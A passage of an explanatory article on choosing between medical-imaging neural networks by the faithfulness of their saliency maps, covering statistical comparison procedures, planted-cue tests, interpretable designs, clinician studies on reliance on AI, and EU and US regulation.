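The detectors should also be well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the scans they rate as 80% likely to show disease do show it. Developers can often correct an overconfident network by dividing all its class scores by one constant. This doesn't change the predicted classes or the order of the pixels in an input-gradient map of the class score. But it changes the Deletion AUC, which depends on probabilities, so researchers should calibrate both networks before running removal tests.

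The networks also need testing on images from a source neither has seen, such as another hospital or forgery tool. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Aktas and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that detected collapsed lungs by the chest drains used to treat them, and mammography networks that learned the look of one manufacturer's images. A network that relies on chest drains will do badly on untreated patients, and testing it on them reveals this without a saliency map. Only networks that perform similarly on all these measures are worth comparing by their saliency maps.

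### A procedure for comparing two networks

*Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI* (2022) sets five criteria for explanation methods in clinical use and applies them to 16 heat-map methods. Those guidelines are for a developer choosing an explanation method. Choosing between networks takes further steps, each of which catches a different failure:

1. Fix a tolerance for each performance measure and test both networks on the same cases. This catches a real performance gap that a small test set would hide.
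2. Train each architecture with several seeds. This catches a difference that comes from one lucky run.
3. Explain every network with several methods, at least one of them model-agnostic. This catches a method that works poorly on one architecture, as Grad-CAM did on the wafers where RISE succeeded.
4. Run each removal test with at least two fills, and with a random order as a control. This catches a ranking that depends on how the networks react to the fill, like the wafer ranking that changed under blur.
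5. Report the paired difference between the architectures with an interval. This catches a gap no larger than the variation between runs.
6. Plant a known cue in the training images and check whether the maps find it. This catches maps that score well but miss evidence the network demonstrably uses.

For the paired performance test, let $b$ be the number of cases that only the first network classifies correctly, $c$ the number that only the second does, and $n$ the number of all cases. The difference in accuracy and its standard error are

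$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If $b$ and $c$ are both 60 in a set of 2,000 scans, the difference is zero and its 90% interval runs from −0.9 to 0.9 percentage points. With a tolerance of one point, the networks therefore count as matched in accuracy, with a 5% risk of error. It is much harder to show that their sensitivity matches. If 12 of the 100 diseased scans are found only by the first network and 10 only by the second, the interval runs from −5.7 to 9.7 points. Even if each network alone found 11 in every 100, it would take about 240 diseased scans to bring the interval within five points either way. An ordinary significance test can't show that the networks match, because it can also fail to find a difference when there are too few cases.

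The maps' scores need an interval too. With only three pairs of runs for the matched CNNs in the wafer study, the 95% interval for the difference in Deletion AUC runs from about −0.04 to 0.10. The data therefore don't establish which network scores better, let alone which has the more faithful maps.

Researchers should also decide in advance which comparison will count. Two architectures with five seeds, three explanation methods and two fills already produce 60 sets of scores, and anyone who searches through them afterwards will probably find some that favour each network.

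To plant a cue, researchers can add a small mark to most of the diseased training images and few of the healthy ones, and retrain both networks. They compare each network's output on test images with and without the mark. If the mark raises the disease score, the network uses it, and a faithful map should show that. Because the unmarked image already exists, nobody has to choose a fill, and missingness bias doesn't arise. If the mark affects both networks about equally but a method highlights it on only one, the difference probably comes from the method.

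The position of the mark should vary, because any map that favours the centre will highlight a central mark. The mark should also resemble the real evidence in size and contrast, since a method that detects a bright square may still miss the faint traces left by an image generator. Even with a well-designed mark, the test uses retrained networks rather than the ones that will be deployed, so it provides evidence about how a method works on an architecture, not about any particular map.

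### Change the network, the method or the type of model?

When two networks perform equally well, choosing the one with more faithful maps sacrifices no accuracy. It can also prevent harm, because developers who see a faithful map highlighting chest drains can discover that the network relies on this shortcut before patients depend on it. However, nobody knows how much accuracy a better faithfulness score is worth. Finding two more of every 100 diseased scans clearly helps patients, but there is no known benefit to them from lowering Deletion AUC by 0.03. It is therefore reasonable to use faithfulness as a tie-breaker, and only if the advantage persists across seeds, explanation methods and fills.

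The best argument for keeping the network is that another architecture's apparent advantage often disappears when the explanation method changes. In Cai and colleagues' retraining test, adding noise to Integrated Gradients brought Swin-T's score level with ResNet50's. Changing the method also requires no new training or clinical validation of the network. But developers may try many methods and keep whichever gives the best score or the most sensible-looking maps. A separate set of images, used only for the final check, protects against choosing a method for its score alone. Durak and colleagues warn radiologists against choosing the map that matches clinical intuition, because doing so defeats the purpose of checking the network.

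In 2019, Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models instead of explanations of black-box networks. She reasoned that an explanation that matched a network perfectly would be the network itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate. Durak and colleagues see a strong case for an interpretable model when its performance is comparable, but consider separate explanation methods crucial for auditing the black-box networks that dominate clinical use.

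The cost in accuracy depends on the design. In Hesse and colleagues' benchmark, the B-cos network almost matched the ordinary ResNet-50, while BagNet-33 was about twelve points behind. Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, designed a CNN whose final feature maps are themselves saliency maps. It assigns $R$ of them to each class and averages them over all $Z$ positions to get the class score:

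$$S_c = \frac{1}{RZ}\sum_{k\in K_c}\sum_{i,j}H^k_{ij}$$

Here $K_c$ is the set of feature maps for class $c$. Farvardin and Chapman prove that averaging these maps gives exactly the Grad-CAM map. They report that the network performs well compared with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

Yet the network's built-in maps scored below perturbation methods such as RISE when the researchers removed pixels. An interpretable last step doesn't make the whole network interpretable, because each position in the last layer still depends on a wide area of the image, as in a ResNet. The network also divides each class score by the sum of all class scores, so evidence for another class lowers a class's probability without appearing on that class's map.

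An ensemble avoids choosing a single network. The ensemble in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* predicted authenticity ratings better than single networks did, and masking parts of an image produced a map for the whole ensemble. For input gradients, averaging the maps of $K$ networks gives the exact map of their average score:

$$\nabla\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}S_k\right) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla S_k$$

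Averaging across networks also reduces the part of a gradient map that depends on the seed. For Woerl and colleagues' ResNet18 networks, using ensembles of ten instead of single networks would raise the similarity of two gradient maps from about 0.26 to about 0.78.

A model can have more repeatable maps and still rely on poor evidence, however. An ensemble of the two networks from the opening section, one using $x_1$ and the other $x_2$, relies on both features. If $x_1$ is a lesion and $x_2$ a chest drain, a faithful map marks both, and the ensemble still relies partly on the drain as a shortcut. If a hospital runs only one of the networks to save computing time, the averaged map explains a model the hospital isn't using.

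The most cautious option is to use saliency maps to study a network's behaviour over many images, but not to justify single decisions. A developer who sees chest drains highlighted in 200 X-rays can cover the drains and measure how the network's predictions change. A doctor with one patient usually can't run that test, and faithfulness scores are averages, so they don't guarantee that any particular map is faithful. Medical studies have also found maps that mark a real abnormality while the network names the wrong disease. Showing maps to doctors may still help them notice something they would have missed, which experiments can test.

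### Do explanations improve experts' decisions?

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 34 that explicitly measured effects on decisions, 23 reported an improvement. But this count mixes the benefit of explanations with the benefit of AI predictions. It includes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI and 87.7% with its predictions. Adding SmoothGrad maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

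Two other studies that Ud Din and colleagues rate as having a low risk of bias are no more encouraging. In the only real-time test in a working hospital, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM maps and didn't change their diagnoses. Since the predictions had no effect either, this doesn't show whether the maps could have helped physicians who took the predictions seriously. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations reduced diagnostic agreement. Most of the other evidence is weak, because about 60% of the studies had a high risk of bias and the median study involved only ten clinicians.

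Some results are more favourable. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists reached a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations were added (p = 0.013). This is a better comparison because both conditions included the AI's predictions. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The explanations were designed to resemble a dermatologist's own, so the benefit may not carry over to an ordinary heat map.

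A larger gain with Grad-CAM is harder to interpret. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists went from 96.7% to 99.9% accuracy on 912 images, and read them about 25% faster. But they always read each scan without the maps first, and seeing it again could improve both accuracy and speed. The maps also overlapped well with the lesions, which would help a radiologist find the lesions whether or not the maps were faithful.

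One case shows how a saliency map can help. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* describes a photograph of a person with Noonan syndrome, a genetic condition that the AI identified correctly. Clinicians who also saw explanations improved more and were more confident. An expert noted that the saliency map drew attention to the downward slant of the eyes, a classic sign of the syndrome. The researchers chose this image because the two groups differed so much on it, so it shows a possible benefit but not how often that benefit occurs.

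### When the AI is wrong

Wrong AI advice can make radiologists much less accurate even without a persuasive saliency map. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a category supposedly suggested by AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. An explanation that helped radiologists recognise such errors would be very valuable.

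There is little evidence that explanations usually prevent people from over-relying on a model. Only six of the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed tested this explicitly. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, which used explanations from SHAP and decision trees, clinicians followed the AI on 86% of the cases it had misclassified. The study with mixed results used a network that explains its decisions by comparing parts of an image with learned examples. Its explanations raised confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions, so an interpretable design doesn't prevent over-reliance.

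Both studies that found a benefit used systems designed to counter over-reliance, for example by presenting contrasting explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, also describes a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), a study led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the benefits and risks of AI explanations in diagnosing skin disease vary with the user's expertise.

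Doctors can also go wrong by ignoring correct advice. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a randomised trial, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, in which 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding in 50 head scans without AI, with AI predictions alone, and with predictions plus annotated overlays. The AI's advice was correct in 80% of cases. Rejecting correct advice reduced overall performance more than accepting incorrect advice did, perhaps partly because participants had four times as many chances to reject correct advice.

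When the advice was correct, explained AI raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 1.84 compared with no AI. Readers who were right 80% of the time on their own would be right about 88% of the time with the AI. But a reader who copied every prediction would have been right every time on these cases, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the overlays and how much from the advice. Yesil reports only one direct comparison with plain predictions, in which explained AI was rated slightly more useful. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, which appears to describe the same trial, mentions additional eye-tracking and think-aloud sessions to study how readers used the advice.

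None of these experiments gave doctors two equally accurate networks whose maps differed in faithfulness, so a hospital can't use them to estimate how much its diagnoses would improve with more faithful maps. An unfaithful map that still marks the right spot could help a radiologist as much as a faithful one on a given scan, although it would be useless for finding out what the network relies on.

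### What regulators require

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make each system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's capabilities and limitations. Article 14 requires oversight by people who are able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override it when necessary.

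Neither article applies to these systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including some in law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as medical devices, that are covered by the laws in Annex I. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* attributes the delay mainly to missing technical standards.

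The three kinds of detection therefore face different rules:

| Use | Position under the AI Act | When Articles 13 and 14 apply |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | High-risk if the device needs an outside conformity assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Forensic detection of fakes | Probably high-risk if police use it to judge the reliability of evidence | 2 December 2027 |
| Industrial inspection | Usually not high-risk if it only checks product quality | Usually not applicable |

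Systems on the market before these dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Industrial inspection can still fall under stricter rules if it protects people's health and safety. For machinery, the 2026 amendments moved most of those rules out of the AI Act and into the machinery law. A proposal by the European Commission (2025) could also change the position of medical devices by revising both the medical device rules and the list in Annex I.

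Article 86 gives people who are significantly affected by certain decisions a right to have the organisation responsible explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers most Annex III uses but not medical devices. It still applies from 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so its practical effect before December 2027 is unclear. In any case, an organisation could explain a system's role in a decision without producing a saliency map.

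In the United States, software that analyses medical images falls under the Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical devices, however transparent it is. Durak and colleagues note that the agency and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles for machine learning in 2021 and for transparency in 2024. These non-binding principles encourage manufacturers to disclose a system's performance and limitations and, where appropriate, information about how it works.

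None of these provisions explicitly requires anyone to test whether a saliency map is faithful. Article 14 arguably makes such a test necessary when a provider offers maps as a way to interpret the output, since an unfaithful map would prevent users from interpreting the output correctly. But regulators would need a measure to enforce, and Durak and colleagues report that no agreed standard exists. They cite a review of 490 radiology studies that used deep learning. Of these, 179 included explanations, and only one formally measured their quality.
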